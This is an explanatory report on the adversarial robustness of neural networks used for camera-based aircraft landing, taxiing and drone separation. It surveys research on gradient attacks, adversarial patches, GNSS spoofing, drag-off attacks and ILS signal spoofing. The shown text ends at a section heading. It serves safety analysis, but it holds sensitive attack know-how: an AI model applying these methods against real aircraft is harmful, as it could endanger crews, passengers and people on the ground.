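# Adversarial robustness of neural networks for aircraft landing and separation

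## What the networks do and what an adversarial input is

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving acceptable outputs when its inputs contain errors, including errors introduced deliberately to make it fail. In aviation, engineers are developing neural networks to find the runway during landing and to keep aircraft apart in flight. Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The aviation networks take in camera images, satellite positions and the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Any of these inputs can be wrong, and an outsider can falsify some of them.

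### Landing from a camera image

Airliners have long been able to land under computer control, but according to Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas*, this takes a certified aircraft, suitable airport equipment, an authorised procedure and a trained crew. The airport equipment is usually an instrument landing system (ILS), a set of ground transmitters whose radio beams mark the path down to the runway, and many small airfields don't have one. Satellite navigation doesn't need these beams, but jamming can block it, and an attacker can send false satellite signals that make a receiver report a wrong position, which is called GNSS spoofing. A camera on the aircraft avoids these problems because it needs neither radio beams nor satellite signals.

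Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a camera-based landing aid for small aircraft and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. A forward-facing camera takes six 12-megapixel pictures a second, and one neural network detects runways in the full picture. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software crops the area around it and resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network turns this crop into six numbers: the two coordinates of the point where the runway's edges would meet if extended to infinity, three angles, and the distance in the image to the runway's near end.

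The rest of the software is conventional. A geometric formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway, which is called pose estimation. In a single picture, a wide runway far away can look the same as a narrow one nearby, so the formula also needs the runway's true width, which comes from a database. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for noisy measurements, then combines each new estimate with a prediction from the aircraft's recent motion. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is left or right of the intended path and how far above or below it, much as an ILS would show.

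Hand-written image-processing rules could in principle do the networks' job. But according to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an account from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, such rules are too brittle when the surroundings vary, and a network trained on many pictures generalises better. This matters for an aircraft meant to land almost anywhere, because its surroundings will vary widely.

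### Separation assurance and collision avoidance

Separation assurance means keeping aircraft a required distance apart by changing their speed or course early. Air traffic controllers normally do this. The case for automating it is based on traffic levels that do not exist yet. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023), in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, modelled an air-taxi service over New York City with 29 landing sites and up to about 200 simultaneous operations, and they argue that only new kinds of automation can handle such dense traffic. Their network receives the aircraft's heading, altitude, speed and coming waypoints, and similar data for the traffic around it. Every four seconds it selects one of six actions: slow down, hold speed, speed up, descend, hold altitude or climb.

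Delivery drones pose a simpler version of the problem. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which each drone follows a fixed route and the network controls only its speed, which it can raise or lower by 2.57 m/s or leave unchanged. The network's input is a table with one row for the drone itself and one for each of up to five neighbours. Each row contains two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to destination and last action, so a full table has 36 numbers. All the rows depend on satellite positioning, the first through the drone's own receiver and the others through its neighbours' broadcasts, so interference over one district can corrupt the whole table at once.

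Both groups used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in a simulator that gives numerical rewards and penalties. The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass closer than a set distance. Zongo and colleagues set that distance at 100 m. Brittain and colleagues counted an NMAC only if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the two studies' NMAC counts are not directly comparable.

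*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) discusses collision avoidance together with separation assurance. Separation assurance operates throughout the flight and balances distance against delay. Collision avoidance is the last resort, and acts only after separation has broken down, by warning the crew or ordering a manoeuvre. Airliners have carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS for decades. Its intended successor, ACAS X, replaces fixed rules with a probabilistic calculation of how an encounter is likely to develop, and FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators have acted to permit it in commercial airspace. Both systems withhold manoeuvre orders close to the ground, and an FAA programme manager told investigators that neither would have issued one before the January 2025 collision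 over the Potomac in Washington.

Engineers want to use neural networks in collision avoidance because they save computer memory. Without a network, engineers solve the decision problem in advance and store the results in a lookup table, with a score for each possible manoeuvre in each possible encounter. For ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for onboard computers. The ACAS Xu networks, 45 small research networks that imitate the table, fit in about 3 megabytes. They have since become the usual test case for mathematical proofs about neural networks.

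### What is in service and what is research

ILS-guided landing and table-based collision avoidance are in service, and neither needs a neural network. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, November 2024) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Another Daedalean product seemed most likely to reach the cockpit first. It spots nearby aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot of a small plane, but does not steer the plane. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) gave early 2025 as the expected date of approval. By June 2025, the expected date had moved to the end of that year, with two of four regulatory audits complete, according to sponsored content from AIN (2025).

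Camera-based landing of airliners is further off. In June 2026 Airbus (2026) presented its Vision Landing Application, which analyses runway features from onboard cameras to provide an extra, independent source of position. Airbus described it as still in research and far from commercial certification. A month later Merlin landed a Cessna 208B autonomously at the Oshkosh air show. AVweb's *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* mentions hundreds of earlier autonomous flights at test sites but does not explain how the aircraft located the runway, so it is unclear whether the landing relied on neural networks. Both of the separation networks described above have worked only in simulated traffic.

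### Networks and adversarial perturbations

A neural network is a large formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Successive layers of these units form a piecewise linear function, which means that the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the inputs within each region. The slope changes sharply at the borders between regions.

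Daedalean's runway-geometry network runs as four copies, each with about 2.25 million weights, and the software averages their answers. A training algorithm sets the weights. It computes a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. To do this, it needs the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same calculus to find how the loss changes as each *input* changes.

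An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input, chosen to make the output wrong. The change must be limited, because anyone could defeat a landing system by replacing the whole image with an unrelated one. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make to any single input. For pixels the budget is written ε, and each pixel value may rise or fall by at most ε. For positions and speeds it is written κ, and it varies by type of input because the units differ. Zongo and colleagues allowed 60 m in each position coordinate, 2 m/s in speed and 5° in heading. The budget is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants.

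Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known recipe in 2015. It takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The attack changes every input by the full budget, increasing it where that raises the loss and decreasing it otherwise. For example, suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, and an attacker who wants a low result can change a and b by up to 0.1 each. Lowering a and raising b by 0.1 reduces the result by 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the most the budget allows. The attacker needs only the signs of the slopes, 2 and −3, to choose these changes, but the sizes of the slopes determine how much the result can fall.

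Random errors in a network's inputs mostly cancel one another, but errors of the same size can be chosen so that they all push the output the same way. If a unit gives equal weight to n inputs, random errors typically shift its output in proportion to the square root of n, and chosen errors shift it in proportion to n. A 128 by 128 colour crop contains 49,152 numbers, so chosen errors produce a shift about 220 times as large as random ones. For a traffic table of 36 numbers, the factor is only six. Real networks have unequal weights and many layers, but the arithmetic suggests why changes too faint to notice can mislead an image network, while attacks on a traffic network generally need errors of many metres.

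The one-step formula treats the network as linear over the whole range of permitted changes. Zongo and colleagues derive a version of it for drone traffic and work out the error this introduces. (Their formula has a minus sign because their adversary lowers an estimate of future safety instead of raising a loss.) For a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of the budget. For a piecewise linear network, the formula is exact if all the permitted inputs lie within one linear region. That is plausible for a very small budget, but much less so for a drone whose position might be off by 60 m in any direction when its network considers traffic only out to 500 m.

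Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking repeated steps, each smaller than ε. After each step, the attacker moves any input that has gone beyond the budget back to its limit, which is the projection, and recomputes the gradient at the new point. This lets PGD follow the network's slope as it changes from region to region. With enough steps and several starting points, it usually finds worse inputs than the one-step formula does, but it can still miss a harmful input, so a failed search does not prove that none exists.

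Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the weights, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the network. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either submit many inputs and observe the outputs, or train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the perturbation also works on the original. A stranger with a radio transmitter near an airport is closer to a black-box attacker. Researchers still mostly report white-box results, because weights can leak and because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less.

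### Attack, degradation and unfamiliar conditions

Most bad inputs are not caused by an attacker. Fog, glare and dusk degrade camera images. Buildings reflect satellite signals, and Zongo and colleagues cite measurements showing that these reflections cause position errors of 10 to 60 m in city streets. For spoofing, which is a deliberate attack, they give a success rate of 5 to 40% in field demonstrations. When Balduzzi and colleagues tested the Daedalean system over Florida in March 2021, it coped with severe sun glare on several approaches but did not detect the runway at all on the last landing of the evening. FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway when the system could not detect it.

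Other inputs are clear but unlike anything in the training data. On the same flights the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. In the validation data, the errors for one real runway were all in the same direction, enough to shift the computed glide path vertically, and the authors thought the most likely reason was a shortage of training images. Developers try to limit this problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as distance, light and weather, in which a system is meant to work. An ODD is only as good as the training data behind it, and no list of conditions would have included the river with two bridges.

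Researchers often analyse all of these in the same way, by looking for the worst input within a stated set. This suits deliberate attacks because the attacker is looking for the same input. It suits natural errors mainly because nobody knows the probability of each pattern of signal reflections in each street, but engineers can measure and defend a bound on the size of the errors. If the network behaves acceptably at the worst point inside the bound, it does so everywhere inside, whatever caused the error. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) traces the approach in reinforcement learning to work by Zhang and colleagues, in which an adversary may alter what the network observes, but only within bounded sets. Zongo and colleagues accordingly use the same model, with the same κ, for spoofing and reflections.

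A bounded set of input changes is convenient to analyze, but it can overstate some risks and miss others. Natural errors, such as those from reflections off an office block, do not line up with a network's gradient, so the worst case is pessimistic for them, perhaps very. The guarantee also covers only inputs inside the set, and a spoofer need not stay within a bound measured from reflections. Unfamiliar conditions fit worst, because changing each pixel in a picture of a runway by at most ε does not produce a picture of a river. To cover such cases, the analyst has to anticipate them and describe a different set.

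### The closed loop

In flight, a network's output moves the aircraft, which changes the network's next input. Because of this cycle, called the closed loop, a wrong output leads to an accident much less reliably than tests on single images suggest.

If the network controlling one of Zongo and colleagues' drones wrongly orders it to speed up from its 20 m/s cruise, and the next observation, a second later, is uncorrupted, the network can reverse the order. The drone is then about 2.6 m from where it should have been. If the network repeats the mistake every second, the drone reaches its top speed of 36 m/s, and after ten seconds it is between 115 and 120 m too far along its route, which is more than the 100 m that defines an NMAC in that study. The simulated results agree with this arithmetic. A network not specially trained to resist perturbations kept NMACs near zero when the adversary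 corrupted up to about a quarter of its observations at random moments, but had about 18 NMACs per episode when the adversary corrupted 95%.

The Kalman filter gives Daedalean's landing system similar protection. It combines each new estimate with the position predicted from the aircraft's motion, weighting each by its uncertainty. The network supplies the uncertainty of its own estimate. A single wrong estimate therefore moves the output only part of the way toward the wrong position, and later accurate estimates correct it. The filter assumes that errors in successive images are independent, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that they are not. Averaged over approaches, errors had to be about three seconds apart to count as unrelated, so at six images a second, about 18 estimates in a row tend to err in the same direction. A constant error is worse, since no later estimate corrects it. This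 happened on one approach in Florida because the database had the runway's width slightly wrong, which made the system steadily underestimate both distance and height. The two errors scaled together, so the computed descent angle stayed within 0.3° of the correct value, but an error in height alone would not have been offset in this way.

An attacker can produce this kind of error on purpose. In what Zongo and colleagues call a drag-off attack, the spoofer matches the genuine satellite signal, captures the receiver, and then moves the reported position away from the true one slowly enough that the implied motion stays physically plausible. Their model doesn't cover this attack because its adversary draws each second's corruption independently of the last.

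## How camera-based landing networks are misled

Each stage of a camera-based landing system works from the output of the one before, so an early error can reach the controls even when all the later software works as designed. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline modelled on Daedalean's, in which machine learning finds the runway and then its corners or edges, and geometry typically computes the position. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) built a complete version, including steering, in a flight simulator and measured how much error it could tolerate.

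### Finding the runway

The first network draws a box around the runway. If it finds nothing, the position estimates stop, which a crew or an autopilot can notice. A box around the wrong object is more dangerous, because the next network will produce corner positions for almost any cropped image it receives. At a large airport, the wrong object can be a neighbouring runway. Its corners are real and its shape is plausible, so the later stages could compute an accurate position relative to the wrong runway. Airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

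The box can also be in roughly the right place but badly aligned, which may cut off a corner of the runway. Some evidence on how often this happens comes from *LARD*, a public image collection first released in 2023. Its second version contains about 110,000 synthetic pictures of runways at 260 airports, seen from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. Bougacha and colleagues trained a standard detector, YOLOv8, on half of the airports and tested it on the other half. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed runways and false detections. A box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true box, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The detector scored 0.967 when the required overlap was 50% and 0.812 when it was 75%. A box of the right size can be a third of its width to one side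 and still pass the 50% test, but only a seventh to pass the 75% test. So the detector rarely missed a runway in these pictures but was less reliable at placing the box, and the software has to leave a margin around the box when it crops.

The test pictures included 8,178 runways at the edge of the operational design domain, where the aircraft's distance or one of its angles was outside the declared range but within twice the limit. The detector found 4,632 of them. Its training had not presented such runways as targets, so the misses are not simply failures. A second detector, trained to find these runways as well as those inside the domain, found 7,808. Its score inside the domain fell to 0.870 at 50% overlap, largely because the test counted its extra detections as errors. A developer therefore has to decide what the network should do just outside the limits, where a real aircraft will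 sometimes be.

The source of the training pictures also affected how well detectors performed. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors of the same design on different mixtures of pictures from five sources: three virtual globes, including Google Earth, and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others, though every source showed the same kind of scene in good weather. The comparison covers only clear days because some of the sources cannot render fog, rain or darkness. The Florida flights described earlier are better evidence about glare and dusk.

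### From corners to a position

Once the software has cropped the picture, the second stage marks the runway's corners and edges, using either a neural network or conventional software. Shoouri and colleagues matched each new picture against stored pictures from an ideal approach, with the corners marked by hand. Errors at this stage are usually a few pixels, and their effect on the computed position depends on their direction.

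The basic relation is that of a pinhole camera. An object of width W at distance Z spans

w = f · W / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. Take f = 3,000, which corresponds to a picture 4,000 pixels across with a field of view of about 67°. A runway 45 m wide, seen from 3,000 m, then spans 3,000 × 45 / 3,000 = 45 pixels. To find the distance, the software turns the formula round: Z = f · W / w. If the second stage reads 44 pixels instead of 45, the computed distance is 3,000 × 45 / 44, or about 3,068 m. One pixel has produced an error of 68 m.

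If the same stage places the whole runway one pixel too far to the left, the computed sideways position changes by only Z / f, which is 1 m. Distance is so much more sensitive because it depends on the small gap between the two runway edges, and one pixel is a large fraction of 45. For small errors, the ratio between the two effects is Z / W, the distance divided by the width of the runway. Both shrink as the aircraft approaches:

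| Distance to runway | Width in picture | Distance error if the width reads one pixel short | Sideways error from a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 45 pixels | 68 m | 1 m |
| 1,000 m | 135 pixels | 7.5 m | 0.33 m |
| 300 m | 450 pixels | 0.67 m | 0.1 m |

The improvement eventually stops in a system like Daedalean's, which resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. The near end of a 45 m runway can span at most 128 pixels of that crop, so each pixel covers at least 0.35 m. At long range, the camera's resolution sets the limit. A sample scenario from Bougacha and colleagues uses images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. At 6,000 m, a 45 m runway is less than seven pixels wide in these images, so a one-pixel error in its width changes the computed distance by about 15%.

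The sideways figure in the example assumes that the software is given the exact direction of the camera. Turning the aircraft by 0.019° also shifts the distant runway by one pixel. To tell a turn from a sideways movement, the software can use the point where the runway edges would meet if extended in the image, because that point moves when the aircraft turns but not when it only moves sideways. An error in locating this point therefore causes an error in the estimated heading, which then causes an error in the estimated sideways position.

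Deliberately chosen errors in the runway's corner positions are more harmful than random ones. The four corners supply eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. The position calculation can therefore average out some random error, and if one corner is badly wrong, the four no longer fit any possible view of the runway. But if all the corners move as they would in a real change of viewpoint, they still fit perfectly, and a geometric check cannot detect the error. For example, moving every corner left makes the aircraft appear farther right, and moving the runway's two sides closer together makes the runway appear farther away.

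Errors can also come from the runway geometry that the system takes as known, as the wrong width in Florida showed. Bougacha and colleagues started with an open worldwide database of runway corners and found that its positions were usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more where an airport had repainted its markings. They had to recalibrate every runway separately for each image source. If a landing system's database gives the width of the 45 m runway as 47 m, every computed distance is 4.4% too long, or 133 m at 3,000 m, even if the networks make no errors.

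### Steering close to the ground

The last stage compares the computed position with the intended path and moves the controls. Shoouri and colleagues simulated a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron 58 with a proportional-integral controller, which responds to both the present error and the sum of past errors. Including the sum is meant to remove any steady deviation, but the controller acts on the measured deviation. If the camera system constantly reports the aircraft 5 m too far left, the controller steers until the measured deviation is zero, and the aircraft settles 5 m to the right of the centreline.

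Distance errors affect height indirectly, because the controller calculates the target height from the estimated distance, using a descent angle of 3°. A distance estimate that is 68 m too long raises the target height by 68 × tan 3°, or about 3.6 m. If the system also measures height from the image, the errors in target height and measured height nearly cancel, as they did on Daedalean's Florida approach. If the height comes from a barometer, nothing offsets the distance error and the aircraft flies 3.6 m too high. The barometer was still well worth having in the simulations. It cut the average height error from 0.69 m to 0.03 m, and the average distance error was only about 4.4 m, which would move the target height by 23 cm.

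Shoouri and colleagues then searched for failures by falsification, which means looking for a simulated run that breaks a written requirement. The requirements limited forward speed, sideways speed, descent rate, and sideways and vertical deviation from the path. In records of real flights, an airliner and a Cessna 172 both broke the forward-speed limit, so the limits only roughly describe a normal approach, and a run can break one without crashing.

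First they gave the controller the true position and added noise to one quantity at a time, increasing the noise until a search tool called Breach found a violation. The controller tolerated errors of up to 15% in distance and 16% in height above the touchdown point, but only 6.5 m in sideways position and 2.5° in heading. At 800 m from the runway, 15% is 120 m, so the controller can tolerate an error like the 68 m in the example. These figures are probably optimistic because Breach made only five attempts at each noise level, and the tests didn't cover combinations of errors, such as a heading error and a sideways error that push the aircraft the same way.

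With the camera system connected, the average sideways error was 0.28 m, far inside the tolerance, and the aircraft met all the requirements when it began on the correct path. A second test used a grid of 441 starting positions, up to 10 m off the path in each direction. When the controller had the true position, it handled sideways offsets from −6 to 7 m and vertical offsets from −9 to 8 m. With the camera, the ranges shrank to −4 to 6 m and −7 to 6 m, which is about 40% less area. In some of the failures, the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the camera's view, and the system then had no measurement it could use to stop the swinging. A test on recorded images would miss this failure, because the aircraft's own movement causes it.

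Near the ground, the tolerance for height matters most because it shrinks as the aircraft descends. At 5 m, where this study's final approach ends, 16% is 0.8 m, only slightly more than the camera system's average error of 0.69 m without the barometer. That average covers the whole approach, and the error at 5 m may well be smaller. Distance hardly matters by then, but an aircraft 1 m lower than its computer reports will touch down early and perhaps hard. There is more room for sideways error on a 45 m wide runway, where the centreline is 22.5 m from either edge, but little time to correct it. An airliner at 70 m/s covers the last 280 m before the threshold in four seconds.

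The runway's corners also leave the camera's view at close range, so Shoouri and colleagues switched to the painted aiming-point markings at a distance of 20 m. Their Kalman filter replaced any corner that jumped far from its previous position with a prediction, but it would accept a slow false drift, as in a drag-off attack. Errors are hardest to correct in the last seconds before touchdown, which neither their tests nor the LARD 2.0 image collection covers. The tests stop before the flare, when the pilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown, and the images stop 280 m short of the runway.

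### Searching for the worst sequence of pictures

The falsification study changed the noise and the starting position but never the pixels. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) changed the pixels, but for an aircraft that was taxiing rather than landing. Researchers now usually call this type of network TaxiNet. A camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B takes one picture a second as the aircraft rolls at 5 m/s, and the software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network uses these 128 numbers to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple formula converts the two estimates into a rudder command.

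The network did well in ordinary tests. In 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, with random starting positions up to 5 m off the centreline, the average offset after 20 seconds was 0.29 m and the largest was about 1 m.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way to make a system fail. It treats the simulator as a black box and uses reinforcement learning to choose a disturbance at every step. The reward favours reaching failure through small disturbances, which are assumed to be more likely than large ones. Searching directly over 128 pixel values at every step would take far too long, so a verification program calculated, for each image, the change within the budget that would push the rudder command furthest to one side. The search then had to choose only the direction and strength of each push. Failure meant straying more than 10 m from the centreline within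 200 m of travel.

Pixel values ran from 0 to 1. With a budget ε of 0.02 the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m, and at 0.027 the search still found no failure. At 0.028, less than 3% of the brightness range, it found one that took 26 steps. At 0.04 a failure took only 11 steps, and pushing the aircraft constantly to the left was enough. At 0.035 constant pushing did not work, and the search found a failure only by turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left. Longer sequences swung the aircraft back and forth across the centreline with growing speed until it left the taxiway. Such sequences can cause a failure without any single image producing a large error.

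For comparison, the study used random changes instead of calculated ones, taking the most harmful of 5,000 samples at each step. With ε at 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 m. Random testing with a similar amount of computation would therefore have passed this network, even though calculated changes could steer the aircraft off the taxiway. However, the calculated changes require the network's weights and direct access to its input, and the study gives no evidence that anyone could produce them from outside the aircraft.

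The network failed because it relied on a few painted features, and one of them was sometimes out of view. The harmful changes darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges, and they had much more effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. In replays of the attack from different starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the taxiway's edge.

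Both failure searches used X-Plane, whose images transferred worst to other sources in the LARD 2.0 comparison. The exact thresholds, such as 0.028, are specific to one small network in one simulator. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because a real camera can also lose sight of the runway in a steep bank and real centrelines also have gaps. Neither study tested optimised pixel changes in a simulated landing. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists adversarial attacks as one of three main challenges for runway detectors and proposes a form of adversarial training as a remedy.

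### Attacks through the scene

An attacker who could alter pixels inside the aircraft's computer would already have broken into it. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that such an attacker would probably have more destructive options than adding faint noise to images. Objects placed in the camera's view are the more realistic threat. Researchers mostly study adversarial patches, printed images optimised to mislead a network. A patch may be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, so the constraint is on its area rather than on how much each pixel changes.

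Patches have worked on small drones at close range. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) mounted printed images on one small drone and flew it in front of another that used a neural network to follow a person. They wanted to draw the second drone along a curve that reached half a metre to either side. Its average distance from that curve was 0.57 m with only the person present, 0.47 m with only the attacking drone, and 0.34 m with both. Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person's movements helped in the last case, so 0.47 m is the cleaner measure, a modest improvement on 0.57 m. They had full knowledge of the network, which works from pictures of only 160 by 96 pixels.

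In February 2026, *FlyTrap*, by Xie, Fakih and colleagues, reported a stronger result, in which a patterned umbrella made person-following drones fly dangerously close to their target. The attack succeeded in every closed-loop trial against a drone the researchers had built themselves, which used a tracking network they knew. It also drew in three commercial models whose software they did not know, and some of those drones were captured or crashed. The result is the closest physical parallel to landing so far because these drones judge distance by the apparent size of the person they follow, much as a landing system judges it by the apparent width of the runway. However, the drones were flying within about 20 m of the target.

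The evidence that attacks work from further away is much weaker. Hartnett and colleagues tested patches against networks that detect vehicles from above. The patches worked in digital tests, where one cut a detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.14. The team then printed several patches, the largest about 1.2 m square. They fixed one to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert, laid others along its route, and filmed with a drone from about 120 m up. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

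The team's checks suggest why. The same patches had some effect in close-up phone pictures, and a patch inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked. But in one digital example, resizing either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect completely. The team had prepared only one of its patches for changes of size, and it had little computing power available. An attacker with more resources might do better, though the team doubts that anyone could make patches work over a wide range of real conditions.

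Two studies from 2026 leave the question open. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared digital and printed patches on a vehicle detector, with cameras 40 to 60 m up. In the digital tests, strips around the vehicle worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. In the printed tests, roof patches worked better. On a side street, they reduced confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 57% in one case and 25% in another. The table of printed results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. The table also lists no printed patch with an ordinary pattern, which would have shown how much of the drop came from merely covering the roof.

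In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) restricted their patches to colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and compared every success rate with that of a control patch of the same size. They found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from the presence of any object. After subtracting the control, no detector lost more than 2.6 percentage points, even in simulation. The simulated effect was larger for other networks, and they compared their printed tests with a simulated rate of 12.1%. They detected no effect in print, but the test was too small to rule out any rate below 13.3%. The printed patches may therefore have failed completely or worked as well as they did in simulation.

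A landing camera sees a patch under different conditions from any of these. The overhead cameras looked almost straight down, whereas an aircraft on a 3° approach sees the ground at a grazing angle that compresses a flat marking about nineteenfold in one direction. With the 3,000-pixel focal length used above, a sheet 1.2 m wide spans about one pixel at 3,000 m. Its apparent size also changes faster as the aircraft approaches. An airliner at 70 m/s takes about four and a half seconds to get 10.5% closer from 3,000 m, but less than half a second from 300 m. A patch as sensitive to size as the one in the desert test would stop working before the aircraft had moved far off course. The umbrella result is a reason not to rely on this, because the effect persisted while the distance was changing, although at a far shorter range.

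A search of research preprints found no test of a physical attack at a real runway or with a full-size aircraft, though companies or militaries may have run such tests. On the published evidence, a physical attack on a landing camera is possible in principle, and close-range drone results are a reason to take it seriously, but nobody has shown that one works over the distances and speeds of an approach.

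### Comparison with radio landing aids

Attackers can also mislead the instrument landing system, which contains no neural network, because its receiver cannot check who sent the signals. Ground transmitters send two tones, at 90 and 150 Hz, that are equally strong along the correct path. If the aircraft drifts to the right of the centreline, the 150 Hz tone becomes stronger and the cockpit needle signals the pilot to steer left.

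Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, showed in the laboratory that false signals could control the needle of aviation-grade receivers in real time. They then simulated a complete automatic landing in X-Plane under the attack, and the aircraft touched down between 18 m and more than 50 m from the intended point. A sideways error of 50 m would be more than twice the distance from the centreline to the edge of a 45 m runway. The touchdown figures come from simulation, as do nearly all the camera results. However, the receiver test used real equipment, and there is no equivalent test for the landing camera.

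The radio attack is also more general than an adversarial patch, which is optimised for one network and may not affect another. Every receiver interprets the two tones in the same way because the signal follows a public standard, so an attacker needs to know nothing about the particular aircraft. The radio system is also not easy to fix. Sathaye and colleagues note that even with cryptographic signatures, an attacker could still record and replay genuine signals.

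False radio guidance is most dangerous in fog, when pilots cannot see the runway and are trained to trust their instruments. A patch, by contrast, has to be visible to the camera, and when it is, a pilot can usually see the runway too. In good visibility, according to *LARD*, procedures require the pilot to see the runway by a set distance. That safeguard is weakest on flights with a single pilot or none on board, which Shoouri and colleagues give as a reason for automating landings.

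Replacing radio guidance with a camera would therefore exchange a well-demonstrated weakness for one that is less well understood. Using both is more promising, and Airbus presents its landing camera as an additional source of position. To mislead such an aircraft without causing a detectable conflict, an attacker would have to falsify both the radio signal and the picture and keep them consistent as the aircraft moves. If only one is false, the two positions will drift apart and the system can detect the error, but the disagreement alone does not show which source is wrong.

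## How separation and collision-avoidance networks are misled

An aircraft with a landing camera can check the camera against radio guidance, but a small drone often has only satellite positioning to locate itself and its neighbours. Every row of its separation network's input table depends on that positioning.

### One source behind many inputs

Airliners are less exposed because controllers can check their positions by radar, and TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft by timing its radio replies, without using satellites. Small drones in the United States broadcast their positions through Remote ID, with no radar to confirm them. Zongo and colleagues point out that each position comes from the drone's own satellite receiver.

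The effect depends on which receivers are wrong, and in which direction. A false position from one neighbour corrupts only that neighbour's row in the input table. An error in the drone's own position affects its position relative to every other drone. If it is really 30 m behind its reported position, every drone ahead appears 30 m too close and every drone behind 30 m too far away. If all the receivers in a district are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between drones stay correct, and only distances to fixed points, such as a crossing of two routes, are wrong.

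Position errors do the most damage when they differ between drones. Zongo and colleagues let the adversary shift a drone's apparent position by up to 60 m in each coordinate. Shifting two neighbouring drones in opposite directions can therefore add 120 m to their apparent separation along each axis, or about 170 m diagonally. Two drones 100 m apart, already an NMAC in that study, could then appear 270 m apart. Differing errors can come from building reflections, because each drone flies past different walls, or from a false signal that reaches only some of the drones.

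The ACAS Xu networks take as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds, rather than map positions. One position error changes several of these inputs at once. If the intruder is 1,000 m straight ahead and the aircraft's own position is wrong by 60 m sideways, the computed direction is off by 3.4° and the distance by less than 2 m. If the intruder is 300 m away, the same error puts the direction off by 11°. An attacker who can only falsify positions therefore cannot choose each input separately, although most published attacks assume the attacker can.

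### False positions in airline service

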